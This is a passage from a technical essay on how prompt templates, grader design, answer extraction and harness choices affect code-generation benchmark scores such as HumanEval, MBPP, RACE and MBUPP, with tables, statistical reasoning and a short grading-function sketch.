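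The instruction-following rate doesn't depend on the tests, so it could still have distinguished between the chat models, but it would have been harder to interpret. A model that keeps `has_close_elements` may be unable to switch conventions, or it may be following the supplied signature over a general style request. Many users would prefer that it keep the name, since other code may already call the function.

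An evaluator could also keep the template and rewrite the signature and the tests in camelCase. This would remove the contradiction, but the prompt would then supply the style that the model is supposed to produce.

Removing the name creates a different problem, because the tests still have to call the function by some name. Zheng and colleagues' paper doesn't explain how RACE handles this. When asked for camelCase function names, GPT-4o complied 98.8% of the time and 84.1% of its programs passed. That couldn't happen if the tests called snake_case names like `has_close_elements`, so the grader must find the function in some other way, perhaps by reading its name from the answer.

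### Length, comments and the checking rules

The models' behavior depended on the exact length limit in the prompt. GPT-4o met the tightest limit (60 characters and 20 lines) 74.4% of the time and the loosest (79 and 40) 87.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met them 49.4% and 83.5% of the time, and 50.0% of its programs were correct under the tightest limit, compared with 68.9% under the loosest.

Qwen2.5-72B did the opposite, with 92.1% compliance at the tightest limit and 87.8% at the loosest. Every program that meets the tight limit also meets the loose one, so the lower compliance at the loosest limit can't be due to a lack of ability. The model probably shortens its lines when the prompt gives an unusual number and writes normally when the number is familiar. The 79-character limit comes from PEP 8, Python's official style guide.

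Most models added a docstring to each function when asked, often more than 95% of the time. The exceptions included CodeLlama 34B Instruct at 38.4% and WizardCoder-Python 7B at 40.9%. Checking the prompt and continuation together would have hidden these failures, because the HumanEval template already includes a docstring. Commenting every line was harder. GPT-4o-mini complied 95.1% of the time, but GPT-4o complied 76.8% of the time.

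These rates also depend on the checking rules, which seem to have changed between two versions of the paper. The share of correct programs is the same in both versions in all three cases below, so the researchers very likely rechecked the same programs with revised rules.

| Request | Model | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| comment every line | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.8 |
| comment every line | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.0 | 45.1 |
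| snake_case, all names | GPT-4o | 88.4 | 97.6 |

GPT-4o's camelCase rate is 89.6% in both versions, and under the earlier rules it looked slightly better at camelCase than at snake_case. Stripping the prompt removes the conflict with the template, but the compliance rate still depends on the rules used to measure it, and those rules alone can produce differences of ten or even twenty points.

### Where RACE keeps the starter code

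RACE keeps the template in some prompts. Its LeetCode prompts for maintainability and efficiency include starter code, and its ClassEval prompts for maintainability include the skeleton of a class. The LeetCode starter code causes no conflict because the requirements refer to it. A typical requirement is to use the given function and one additional sub-function.

A naming requirement would reintroduce the conflict in reverse. LeetCode's Python starter code uses camelCase method names, so a model could satisfy a camelCase request by leaving them unchanged, while following a snake_case request would break the tests.

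For ClassEval, the skeleton can affect the quality being measured. RACE scores these answers with the Maintainability Index, a formula from the 1990s:

$$\text{MI} = \max\left[0,\ \frac{100}{171}\left(171 - 5.2\ln V - 0.23\,G - 16.2\ln L + 50\sin\sqrt{2.4\,C}\right)\right]$$

*V* is the Halstead volume, a measure of size based on the operators and operands in the code. *G* is the cyclomatic complexity, the number of decision points plus one. *L* is the number of lines, and *C* is the share of comment lines. The comment term can add as many as 29 points out of 100. ClassEval's skeletons describe each method, so if the checker counts these descriptions as comments, a model can gain points by copying them.

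The index is also a weak measure in other ways. CodeLlama 34B Python got the highest value of any model, 85.3, although it solved only 2% of these tasks when asked for maintainable code. OpenAI's o1-mini got the lowest, 64.4, but solved 25%. Short and incomplete code tends to score well on the index.

Keeping the starter code also weakens the argument about leakage, because that argument would apply equally to a familiar LeetCode signature. Zheng and colleagues probably kept the starter code because the tests need to call a known class or method.

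RACE does not compare the same HumanEval+ tasks with and without the template, so it can't show how often the template would have overridden an instruction. Measuring this would take four runs per model, with the template and with the bare description, each with and without the camelCase request. The grader would also have to accept any function name. If a model asked for camelCase used it 90% of the time with the bare description and 40% with the template, the 50-point difference would measure the effect of the supplied signature.

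### Newer studies of readability and complexity

Researchers still use HumanEval and MBPP to study code quality, and the two benchmarks' prompts fix different features of the code in advance. In *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, Gao, He and colleagues (2026) tried to make models write more readable code by adding fixed vectors to the models' internal activations. They extended 300 MBPP tasks with pairs of ready-made programs that differ in comment density, naming or cyclomatic complexity, then mainly tested whether a model could tell the better version from the worse one.

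For a task about reversing the words in a string, the naming pair is the same one-line program with the function named `r_w` in one version and `reverse_words` in the other. The prompt format doesn't conflict with this test because the model judges a name instead of choosing one. The asserts in the standard MBPP prompt would reveal the name, so testing the model's own naming would require a prompt without them.

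Gao and colleagues report that, in a pilot with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, better judgments were associated with a stronger tendency to generate readable code. That supports using judgments as a stand-in for this tendency, but recognizing that `r_w` is a poor name is much easier than consistently choosing good names.

The template affects complexity less than naming, since a signature adds no branches or loops. Ashrafi (2026), in *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared six ways of generating code on all 164 HumanEval tasks, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The simplest used a single model call, and others added an analyst that plans, a tester that reviews or a debugger that runs the code. Three set-ups produced code that was 50% to 130% more complex than the other three, with no gain in pass@1.

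Every setup worked on the same tasks, so the wording of the prompts alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the benchmark's examples can still affect the result. In Ashrafi's pipeline, each task comes with visible tests, and the debugger rewrites a program only if it fails one of them. The choice of visible tests therefore determines which programs are rewritten, and rewriting can change their complexity.

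*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of the template's effect on style. The researchers reduced all 164 HumanEval problems and 164 MBPP problems to plain descriptions. They rewrote the HumanEval docstrings as ordinary requests with the same requirements and left the MBPP descriptions unchanged.

They then defined seven possible additions, including the signature, input-output examples, a description of the desired style, and constraints on what to avoid. Each problem got 16 prompts: the bare description, seven prompts with one addition, seven with all but one, and one with everything. Claude 4.6 answered all 5,248 prompts, and the researchers scored the readability of the 5,024 programs that passed the tests. The score combines measurements of names, comments and layout. In its default form,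 it matched human labels on a separate set of programs 74.4% of the time.

The table gives p-values for four of the additions. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the addition had no effect, and Ye and colleagues required it to be below 0.01.

| Part of the prompt | Added to the bare description | Removed from the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 0.239 | 0.003 |
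| Style description | 0.001 | 0.795 |
| Constraints | 0.001 | 0.807 |
| Input-output examples | 0.257 | 0.643 |

Adding a signature to the bare description made no significant difference, but removing it from the full prompt did. Ye and colleagues suggest that the signature gives the model a structure to build on. Another explanation is that the score measures names, and the signature supplies some of them. If the scored code includes the signature, part of the effect is the model copying text that the researchers wrote.

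The style description and the constraints show the opposite pattern, probably because they overlap. When one is missing from the full prompt, the other still provides an instruction to write readable code.

All seven additions together explained less than 30% of the variation in readability, so the template seems to have a modest effect on this broad score. It can matter more for a specific requirement such as camelCase, because a single name in the signature can determine whether the answer complies.

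Like RACE, the study leaves out the original HumanEval prompts. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting the docstrings may have subtly changed the model's output, and leave the comparison with the original docstrings to future work.

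## Removing the template and grading the code that comes back

For RACE, Zheng and colleagues extracted the description from each HumanEval docstring, while Ye and colleagues rewrote the docstrings as ordinary requests. Either way, someone has to decide which parts of a docstring are the task, and the original tests may reject correct code written from what is left. A careful conversion takes five steps:

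1. Take the description out of the docstring or, in MBPP, separate it from the asserts.
2. Decide whether the worked examples stay.
3. Remove hints about the method that no test checks.
4. Rewrite whatever has become ambiguous.
5. Change the grader so that it can test a function whose name, arguments and return type the prompt no longer fixes.

### Two problems, step by step

The task in HumanEval/136 is to find the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list. MBPP's `text_match` searches for lowercase letters joined by an underscore. The table shows what each prompt loses when the template is removed.

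| Step | HumanEval/136 | `text_match` |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the description | the function's name | the name, the type of the argument, and the exact results that the tests check |
| Drop the examples | what to return when only one of the two numbers is missing | nothing more, because the asserts were the only examples |
| Remove method hints | nothing, because it has none | the phrase "using regex" |
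| Rewrite | one clearer sentence restores the lost rule | no natural wording restores the results |
| Change the grader | accept any function name | accept any name and several kinds of result |

HumanEval/136 loses little when the template is removed because its description gives most of the interface, including the list input, the output tuple (a, b), and which number goes in each position. The instruction for missing numbers, "return them as None", is ambiguous because it could mean that both values become `None` if either is missing. The docstring's first example, with the answer `(None, 1)`, rules this reading out. An evaluator who drops the examples can remove the ambiguity by writing that *a* is `None` if the list has no negative integer and *b* is `None` if it has no positive one.

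`text_match` is much harder to strip fairly. Uniyal and colleagues print its three tests, which expect the message `'Found a match!'` for `aab_cbbbc` and `'Not matched!'` for `aab_Abbbc` and `Aaab_abbbc`.

Without these tests, the description could mean a function that checks one string, one that picks the matching strings out of a list, or one that extracts the matching part of a string. A programmer who chose the first reading would probably return `True` or `False` and fail every test. The third test also requires the whole string to fit the pattern, which the description doesn't mention. `Aaab_abbbc` contains `aab_abbbc`, the kind of sequence the function should find, but the expected answer for this string is no match.

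A rewritten description could add that rule, but a model could pass the original tests only if the description quoted the two messages, which would put part of the template back. For a problem like this, the grader has to be changed instead.

Removing the method hint does not affect grading, because a program could pass the tests without using a regular expression. It can still change how hard the task is, since naming a suitable tool helps a model get started.

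### How published conversions differ

Zheng and colleagues describe RACE's conversion as extracting the "core task descriptions". They don't say whether these include a docstring's examples, which matters for problems like HumanEval/136.

*OctoPack* introduces HumanEvalPack, which extends HumanEval to repairing and explaining code, so a HumanEvalPack score may not measure the ability to write a function.

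A dataset on Hugging Face rewrites HumanEval tasks as plain instructions, calls every function `solution`, and gives each task in two wordings. For HumanEval/25, the short one asks only for the prime factors of an integer. The longer one adds that the factors should form a list in ascending order, that repeated factors should appear repeatedly, and that their product should equal the input. The tests are labeled by requirement, with one label for basic factorization and three for the other requirements, apparently so that an evaluator can see which requirements a model meets when the prompt doesn't state them. A program that returned the factors in descending order would lose credit for the order but not for the factorization.

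BigCodeBench was designed with two prompt formats. EvalScope's *BigCodeBench* entry lists 1,140 Python tasks that use 139 libraries and 723 different library calls. According to *Conv-to-Bench* (dos Santos, Castro and colleagues, 2026), a model writes code from a docstring in the Complete format and from a brief instruction in the Instruct format. Both formats cover the same tasks, so the gap between a model's two scores shows how much the model depends on the fuller prompt.

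| Conversion | Function name | Arguments | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPL-E's version of MBPP | kept | kept | removed |
| HumanEval with `solution` | replaced | described in words | removed |
| RACE | removed | removed | not stated |
| MBUPP | removed | removed | removed |

These conversions remove such different amounts that a result for "HumanEval as instructions" says little until the reader knows what the instructions still contained.

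### Ways to grade a function with an unknown name

The simplest solution is to tell the model what to call the function. Cassano and colleagues did this by adding signatures to MBPP. Their printed example gives `smallest_missing` one parameter, but the hidden tests pass three arguments, so a model given that prompt would fail every test. The example is presumably a simplification of the real prompt.

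Giving the model only a function name leaves the arguments and return type unspecified. The name `solution` fits both camelCase and snake_case, so it avoids a format conflict, but a check of function names can't use it to tell which convention the model follows.

The alternative is to let the model choose the name and connect the tests to the function afterwards. Khojah and colleagues renamed every generated function before testing it, and Uniyal and colleagues rename each function in an answer to `f`. Renaming sounds trivial but has a trap. If the grader changes only the line that defines the function, a recursive function goes on calling itself by its old name and crashes. It is safer to run the answer, collect the functions it defines, and pass each one to the tests:

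```python
from types import FunctionType

def solved(answer, assertion_sets):
    space = {}
    exec(answer, space)
    functions = [v for v in space.values() if isinstance(v, FunctionType)]
    return any(passes(f, tests) for f in functions for tests in assertion_sets)
```

Here `passes` would run one set of tests on one function. The last line is lenient in two separate ways. Looping over `functions` allows any function in the answer to pass, and looping over `assertion_sets` allows that function to have any of several interfaces.

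The grader has to accept any function that passes because models often write helper functions, and a bare description doesn't specify which function is the main one. However, a helper may pass when the main function is wrong. The sketch above would even test imported functions. For HumanEval/47, which asks for a median, an answer that imported Python's `median` and then misused it would count as solved. A grader can avoid that by skipping imports, but it can't always distinguish a helper from the main function.

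If the generated code expects a list but the tests supply a string, renaming the function or accepting a function with any name doesn't help. Only a grader with several sets of tests can handle that mismatch.

### How Microsoft built MBUPP

MBUPP is a version of MBPP that Uniyal and colleagues at Microsoft designed for prompts that contain only a description. They assume the user wants any function that does what the description asks, and doesn't care about its name or the exact form of its input and output.

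They first corrected each description by hand or with a model's help, removing ambiguities and instructions that no test checks, such as a demand to sort with a heap queue. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote three new versions. The first was a direct paraphrase. For the second, the model noted the task, the input and output types, their properties and any edge cases, then wrote a description from those notes. For the third, it paraphrased each note before writing the description. People voted on which version to keep.

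The vote was useful because paraphrasing can make a description worse. One MBPP problem is to write a function that "matches a word at the beginning of a string". In the corrected version, the function matches *if there is* a word there, which suggests a yes-or-no answer. One paraphrase describes matching the beginning of a string to a word, which is less clear than the original.

To extend the tests, the team took one problem at a time, had a model write several programs for it, ran them against the existing asserts, and inspected every program that failed. If the code did what the description asked but had a different interface, they added asserts for that interface. They then searched for other problems where the same mismatch was likely and extended the tests for those too.

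The binary-to-decimal problem shows why a problem may need more than one accepted interface. A natural Python answer is `int(b, 2)`, which expects the binary number as text. Under one interface the input is the number 100 instead, and `int(100, 2)` raises an error. MBUPP accepts three interfaces for this problem: number in and number out, text in and number out, and number in and text out.

| Difference | One accepted test | Another accepted test |
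|---|---|---|
| order of arguments | `f(a, b) == a - b` | `f(b, a) == a - b` |
| an argument the task doesn't need | `f(a, b) == a + 1` | `f(a) == a + 1` |
| separate or grouped coordinates | `f(m, x, y) == m[x][y]` | `f(m, (x, y)) == m[x][y]` |
| the answer alone or with its count | `f([9,9,7]) == 9` | `f([9,9,7]) == (9, 2)` |
| dictionary or list of pairs | `f(a) == {1: 2}` | `f(a) == [(1, 2)]` |
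| check one item or filter a list | `f(a) == True` | `f([a]) == [a]` |
| number or text | `f(2) == 10` | `f(2) == '10'` |

Some changes apply to a single problem. One task asks for a function that splits a string at lowercase letters, and the original test expects `['bC', 'd']` for `'AbCd'`. Uniyal and colleagues call this test wrong and ambiguous, and accept `['A', 'b', 'C', 'd']` or `['A', 'C']`. Differences in the input can combine with differences in the output, so some problems have as many as 16 added sets.

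### The MBUPP scores

Each model received only a problem's description and wrote 25 programs for it at a temperature of 0.4. A problem counted as solved if at least one of the 25 passed every test in at least one accepted set. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. "Original" means MBPP's own descriptions and asserts, with the asserts left out of the prompt.

| Model | Original | Better descriptions | More assertion sets | Both |
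|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.88 | 65.88 | 78.54 | 88.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.15 | 63.52 | 74.46 | 84.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.09 | 66.31 | 75.11 | 83.91 |
| Phi | 54.72 | 61.37 | 69.53 | 81.12 |
| Mistral | 41.42 | 47.00 | 54.94 | 63.95 |

These are pass@25 scores, so they can't be compared with the pass@1 scores that most papers report. The 25 tries matter especially here, because each one is also a new guess at the interface. Suppose a model always gets the logic right but picks the required interface only one time in ten. With independent tries, its chance of at least one pass is

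$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{25} \approx 0.93$$

On a single try it would be 0.1. Samples drawn at a low temperature resemble each other, so extra tries help less in practice. Even so, GPT-4o's 62.88% is a generous measure of how often it can guess what MBPP's tests require. With one answer per problem, interface mismatch would probably lower the score more.

The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 466, which is presumably the size of the set. If so, GPT-4o failed 173 problems in the original form. It solved 73 more when only the grader changed, 14 more when only the descriptions changed, and 118 more when both changed. Together, the two changes eliminated about two thirds of its failures. Much of the apparent difficulty of MBPP without its asserts therefore came from interface mismatch, and vague wording added to the difficulty.

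The two changes together gained more than the sum of their separate gains. One reason may be that a clear description helps only a limited amount while the grader still accepts only one return type. Another possible reason is that the team probably wrote the extra asserts while looking at programs that models had produced from the new descriptions, so the asserts would fit those programs best.

Dividing a model's score under the original asserts by its score under all the sets gives a rough estimate of how often a model that can solve a problem also matches the original interface. With the better descriptions, the ratio is 65.88 / 88.20 for GPT-4o, or about 75%, and between 73% and 79% for the other four models. If MBUPP's extra sets accept only correct programs, the original tests would fail each model on about a quarter of the problems it can solve, and that share is similar for weak and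 strong models.

Uniyal and colleagues say the improvement is much larger for smaller models, which might be more sensitive to ambiguity. That is true of relative gains, which were 54% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-4o. But Mistral gained 22.5 percentage points and GPT-4o 25.3, so Mistral's larger relative gain mostly reflects its lower starting score.

The grader also affects the ranking. Under the original conditions, GPT-3.5 Turbo was level with GPT-4o and 5 points ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. With both changes, it was 4 points behind GPT-4o and slightly behind GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo is unlikely to have written basic Python better than its successor, so its original lead probably came from something else. The model may have recalled more of MBPP's interfaces from training, or its habits may have been closer to those of MBPP's crowdworkers.

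The temperature experiment supports the same conclusion. At a temperature of 0.1, GPT-4 Turbo solved 52.36% of the original problems and 80.04% of MBUPP. At 0.8, where its 25 programs differed more, it solved 62.02% and 87.34%. The added variety helped on both benchmarks, but somewhat more on the original, where a different guess at the interface could turn a failure into a pass.

### Whether many accepted interfaces make passing too easy

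A grader that accepts 16 versions of an answer may also accept wrong ones. How serious this is depends on the kinds of differences the grader allows.

Adding a test set is fairly safe when it expects a different type of result. A function that returns `True` or `False` would fail a set written for functions that filter a list, whatever its logic, so adding that set gives it no extra chance of passing. Most of the differences in the table are differences in type.

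Accepting either argument order is riskier. If the tests accept both `f(a, b) == a - b` and `f(b, a) == a - b`, a program that subtracts the wrong way round passes, because the grader can't distinguish it from one that subtracts correctly but takes its arguments in the other order. This would make the test nearly worthless for a task whose only difficulty is the direction of the subtraction. In most tasks the arguments play very different roles, so a wrong program would still crash with them swapped.

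Some of the added tests may also be wrong. Uniyal and colleagues illustrate their method with a task to detect non-prime numbers, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote a function that filters a list and keeps the non-primes. They print the added asserts as `f([2]) == [2]` and `f([35]) == []`. But 2 is prime and 35 isn't, so a correct filter returns `[]` and `[35]`, and a function that keeps the primes would pass. This may be only a misprint in the paper. If the dataset contains the same asserts, the program they were written for fails them.

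Some correct answers probably still fail. The paper attributes one of GPT-4 Turbo's remaining failures to missing knowledge because its function for converting snake_case to camelCase produced `pythonProgram` instead of `PythonProgram`. Many programmers use "camel case" for names that begin with a lowercase letter, so this looks more like a naming convention that MBUPP doesn't accept. The paper also lists as a failure a formula for the *n*th rectangular number that lacked a division by 2, but the usual formula, *n*(*n* + 1), has no such division. These examples cast doubt on the paper's claim that the sets capture all acceptable answers.

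The lenient grader seems more accurate than the original. People looked at the failing programs before adding a set, and rejecting `int(b, 2)` was clearly a grading mistake. But the paper reports no check of how many newly passing programs were wrong, so 88.20% may be somewhat too high. The sets also came from model-written code, apparently by GPT-4 Turbo in at least some cases, and may match code from OpenAI's models better than code from Phi or Mistral.

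The objection is stronger for a user who cares about the interface. Returning the text `'4'` where the rest of a program needs the number 4 is a bug, even if the conversion is right. Uniyal and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only users who don't mind such differences, and leave a version with fully specified requests, which they call MBOPP, to future work. MBUPP measures whether a model understands a task and can carry it out, but not whether the code would fit into an existing project.

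The results for MBUPP, also by Uniyal and colleagues, don't support the claim in Microsoft's summary that the dataset resolves the challenge of contamination. The new wording still describes the same programs, and training on reworded HumanEval problems was enough to double a CodeLlama model's score. Removing contamination should also lower scores, but all five models did better with the new descriptions. Clearer wording could explain the improvement, but how much the models relied on recall is unknown.

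### Stripped and full prompts on HumanEval+

MBUPP compares graders using only bare prompts. Comparing a bare prompt with a full template requires results from different teams. In RACE, Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 80.5% of HumanEval+ from bare prompts with no added requirement, and GPT-4o-mini solved 78.0%. Their results file on Hugging Face gives the bare-prompt scores for MBPP+. For the full template, *ExecRepoBench* (2024), a paper about completing code within larger projects, gives scores on EvalPlus, whose standard prompts keep the template.

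| Model | HumanEval+ stripped | HumanEval+ full | MBPP+ stripped | MBPP+ full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 82.9 | 90.2 | 64.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 stripped, August 2024 full) | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.0 | 84.8 | 63.0 | 72.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.4 | 81.1 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite Instruct | 72.0 | 75.6 | 62.7 | 70.4 |
| CodeLlama 13B Instruct | 36.0 | 32.3 | 40.7 | 51.1 |

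GPT-4o-mini scored 6.8 points lower on HumanEval+ without the template, a difference of 11 of the 164 problems. GPT-4o's gap was 5.5 points, but it compares the August version with the template to the May version without it. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports a score of 91.0% for the May version on the original HumanEval. The August version scored 6.1 points lower on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval. If the May version dropped by about as much, it would have scored roughly 85% on HumanEval+ with the template, about 4 points above its score without it.

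These gaps are in the expected direction, and they are only suggestive for several reasons:

- Different teams ran the two sides, with different instructions around the task and probably different ways of pulling the code out of the answer.
- "Full template" isn't one format either. The EvalPlus leaderboard tests some models in a chat setting and has others continue the code directly.
- RACE's unexplained way of finding the function to test could push its scores in either direction. If its grader rejects some correct functions, part of the gap is interface mismatch. If it accepts any function that passes, the stripped scores could be slightly too high.
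- GPT-4o's accuracy on the same stripped tasks ranged from 76.2% to 84.1% when RACE added requests about names, line length or comments. That range is wider than the gap in the table.
- CodeLlama 13B did better *without* the template, by six problems. Taking information away shouldn't help, so differences of this size can come from the set-up alone. It is also possible that a weaker chat model handles a plain request better than a half-written function.

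The MBPP+ results are stronger evidence that the template matters. Every model, including CodeLlama, lost at least 7 points, and each lost more than it did on HumanEval+. A change in dataset size doesn't explain the losses, because the percentages with and without the template all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 378, the size of MBPP+ since EvalPlus removed the broken tasks. If stripping the template mainly removes interface information, the loss should be larger on MBPP+, because HumanEval's descriptions usually state the form of the output and MBPP's often don't.

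The stripped MBPP+ scores are also closer together than the stripped HumanEval+ scores. WizardCoder 33B solved 64.6% of stripped MBPP+, the same as GPT-4o, although it trailed GPT-4o by 22 points on stripped HumanEval+. None of RACE's 28 models scored above 65.9% on stripped MBPP+. With the template, o1-mini led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6 points on MBPP+, and without it the lead shrank to 1.3 points. The most likely explanation is that a large share of the stripped tasks require an interface that no model would guess. Even with the asserts in the prompt, most strong models in *ExecRepoBench* scored between 72% and 75% on MBPP+, so the benchmark already has some ceiling, but stripping appears to lower it by roughly 10 points.

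## How wording, prompt wrappers and answer extraction move scores

The instructions around a task and the script that extracts the code, which made the stripped and full HumanEval+ scores hard to compare, can change a score as much as the template does without changing the task. Both are part of the *harness*, the software that builds the prompt, calls the model, extracts the code and runs the tests.

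### One correct answer, five verdicts

Suppose a chat model solves HumanEval/0. Its reply has one sentence of explanation, then the function inside a Markdown code fence (lines of three backticks), then a second fenced block that calls the function on an example. The function repeats the signature, including the type `List`, but leaves out the line that imports it.

| What the harness does with the reply | What Python receives | Verdict |
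|---|---|---|
| runs the whole reply | an English sentence | fail, syntax error |
| cuts the text at the first new function, the 2021 rule for base models | the sentence and an opening fence | fail, syntax error |
| keeps the last code block | a call to a function that doesn't exist | fail |
| keeps the first code block and runs it alone | the function, without the import | fail in Python versions before 3.14, where `List` is undefined |
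| keeps the first code block and puts the original prompt in front | the import, the unfinished function, then the correct one | pass |

A limit on reply length can also cause failures. Jadhav and colleagues allow most models 512 tokens, so a long explanation before the code could leave the function unfinished.

Published harnesses extract code from replies in different ways. *Deferred Commitment Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) joins the prompt to the output, deletes the code fences and uses the structure of the code to find the function. *EpiCaR* looks for a fenced block and adds the function header to incomplete replies, so a model that wrote only the body can still pass. But if a model writes a complete function under another name, the added header sits directly above a second `def` line, and Python rejects the result unless the script also indents the code.

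Extraction can also favor one kind of model. The fine-tuned models in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) had learned to write code fences from their training data, while none of the base model's 6,368 programs contained one. Under raw scoring every fence is a syntax error, so the fine-tuned models would have looked worse at programming than they were. The first fix, which cut the text at any line that began with a fence, missed fences in the middle of a line.

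Jadhav and colleagues asked for code inside JSON and found that some models escaped the line breaks twice, so Python received the characters `\n` instead of a new line. Pass rates fell to nearly zero until the script corrected for this.

### Chat markers, solved examples and sampling

A chat template wraps a request in the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. It is different from the benchmark template, and base models normally run without one. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on a family of code models, found that the Qwen2.5-Coder base models scored significantly higher on HumanEval and MBPP with their official chat template. Without it, their scores were close to those Qwen's developers had published. The Seed-Coder team reported the higher scores for Qwen and ran its own base model, which has no chat template, on plain prompts. Two reports can therefore give different scores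 for the same model, both correct, because only one used the chat template.

The number of solved examples in the prompt varies by benchmark. *Deferred Commitment Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* uses none for HumanEval and three for MBPP, which the standard lm-eval-harness software inserts. Solved examples show a model what form its answer should take, so they ought to reduce extraction failures. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2024) provides some support for this from outside coding. It found that models were less sensitive to the wording of multiple-choice questions after seeing solved examples, with the largest change between zero examples and one.

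Sampling adds variation even when the prompt stays fixed. Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, had GPT-4o answer every HumanEval problem ten times at default settings. With the original prompts, it solved 75% of the problems every time and 3.7% never, which leaves about 35 problems that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed. If each of those were a coin flip, the standard deviation of a single run's score would be

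$$\frac{\sqrt{35 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}}{164} \approx 1.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

Most of the 35 were probably more lopsided than that, so the true figure is lower. Still, a 2-point gap between two single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) repeated part of Khojah and colleagues' experiment on functions from real projects, with three of the original prompt types and the same model (GPT-4o), temperature and tests. On the 195 tasks that both studies scored, the repeat's pass rates were 6.5 points lower on average. The cause is unclear. The repeat used GPT-4o through a different service and capped replies at 1,024 tokens, and either change could have contributed.

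Rudyk and colleagues reached those 195 tasks by dropping 23 others because at least one reply contained no usable code, hit the token limit or repeated itself endlessly. Counting such replies as failures would be just as defensible and would lower the scores of the models that produced them.

### Markdown, JSON and YAML

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, wrote the same prompt content as plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML, two common data formats, and tested OpenAI models from 2023. On HumanEval the best and worst layouts gave these scores, in percent:

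| Model | Best layout | Worst layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 59.8 (JSON) | 40.2 (plain text) |
| GPT-4 32k (June 2023) | 76.2 (plain text) | 22.0 (JSON) |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview (November 2023) | 86.6 (Markdown) | 82.9 (plain text) |

JSON was the best layout for GPT-3.5, but the June version of GPT-4 scored very poorly with it. GPT-4 is unlikely to have lost most of its programming ability because of the layout. The JSON prompt may have led it to reply in a form that the harness couldn't read, although the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

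Layout affected earlier models' scores, but it made little difference to GPT-4o's. Thureck and colleagues split each HumanEval prompt into labeled parts, such as the signature, description and examples, and laid these out in JSON, Markdown and YAML without changing the wording. GPT-4o's average pass rate over ten runs was 90.1% in JSON, 89.0% in Markdown, 88.6% in the original form and 87.3% in YAML.

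In Thureck and colleagues' fifth version, a small model, Mistral 7B, rewrote the docstrings for clarity, and GPT-4o's pass rate fell to 74.8%. The results suggest that the rewriting changed the meaning of some problems, although Thureck and colleagues call all five versions semantically identical. GPT-4o failed 30 problems on all ten attempts with the rewritten docstrings, compared with 6 originally. Random variation would produce mixed results across attempts, whereas consistent failure would be expected if the rewriting had dropped or altered a requirement.

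### Format, persona and urgency together

Real prompts often combine several additions. Jadhav and colleagues tested every combination of three output formats (free-form, JSON, XML), three personas (none, a developer, a senior Python developer) and three levels of urgency (none, a request for care, a production emergency with jobs at stake). Each model answered every HumanEval+ problem once under each of the 27 combinations. Scores are pass@1 percentages.

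| Model | No additions | Best condition | Worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 | 84.8 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3 | 87.8 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2 | 90.2 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 59.8 | 91.5 | 59.8 |

Some spread would appear even if the additions had no effect. The best and worst of 27 noisy scores typically lie about four standard deviations apart, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points would produce a range of about 6 points. That nearly accounts for the spread of the GPT-4.1 models, but not for the 13-to-15-point spread of the GPT-4o models.

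The study's main claim is that additions which are harmless alone do damage in combination. It compares the score *Y* with all three additions to a prediction that adds up their separate effects. If *F*, *P* and *U* are the scores with only a format, a persona or an urgency message, and *B* is the score with no additions, the gap between result and prediction is

$$I = Y - F - P - U + 2B$$

For GPT-4o-mini, this gap was negative in all eight combinations and averaged −7.6 points. But all eight calculations use the same *B* and count it twice. If GPT-4o-mini had scored 77.6% without additions instead of 73.8%, a difference of about six problems, the average gap would be zero.

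This baseline may be low. *ExecRepoBench* reports 84.8% for GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval+ with the template, which is 11 points higher. Jadhav and colleagues build each message from an urgency prefix, format instructions and the benchmark's function, so their condition without additions seems to contain only the function header and docstring. A chat model given only those has to guess what form of reply the harness expects.

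The same weakness could explain o3-mini's results, which were 59.8% without additions and at least 77% in every other condition. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a fixed output format complements the model's hidden reasoning, but that doesn't explain why a persona or an urgent tone alone also added 17 points or more. Any extra instruction may have made the replies easier to extract. The harness recorded how it extracted each answer, but the paper doesn't give the breakdown for o3-mini that would show whether this happened.

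### Harnesses that graded the wrong thing

Jin and Chen (2026) published pairs of correct and buggy programs, many of them based on MBPP, to study how well models review code. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study and found that the released MBPP tests never ran. Each test file puts its three asserts inside a function called `check`:

```python
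def check(candidate):
    assert candidate("abc") == "cba"
```

Python doesn't run the asserts in this definition unless a later line, such as `check(reverse)`, calls the function. Without that call, any program that loads will pass. All 533 programs labeled correct passed this way, and so did 252 buggy ones. When Farrag called the tests, 507 of the programs labeled correct passed and none of the buggy ones did.

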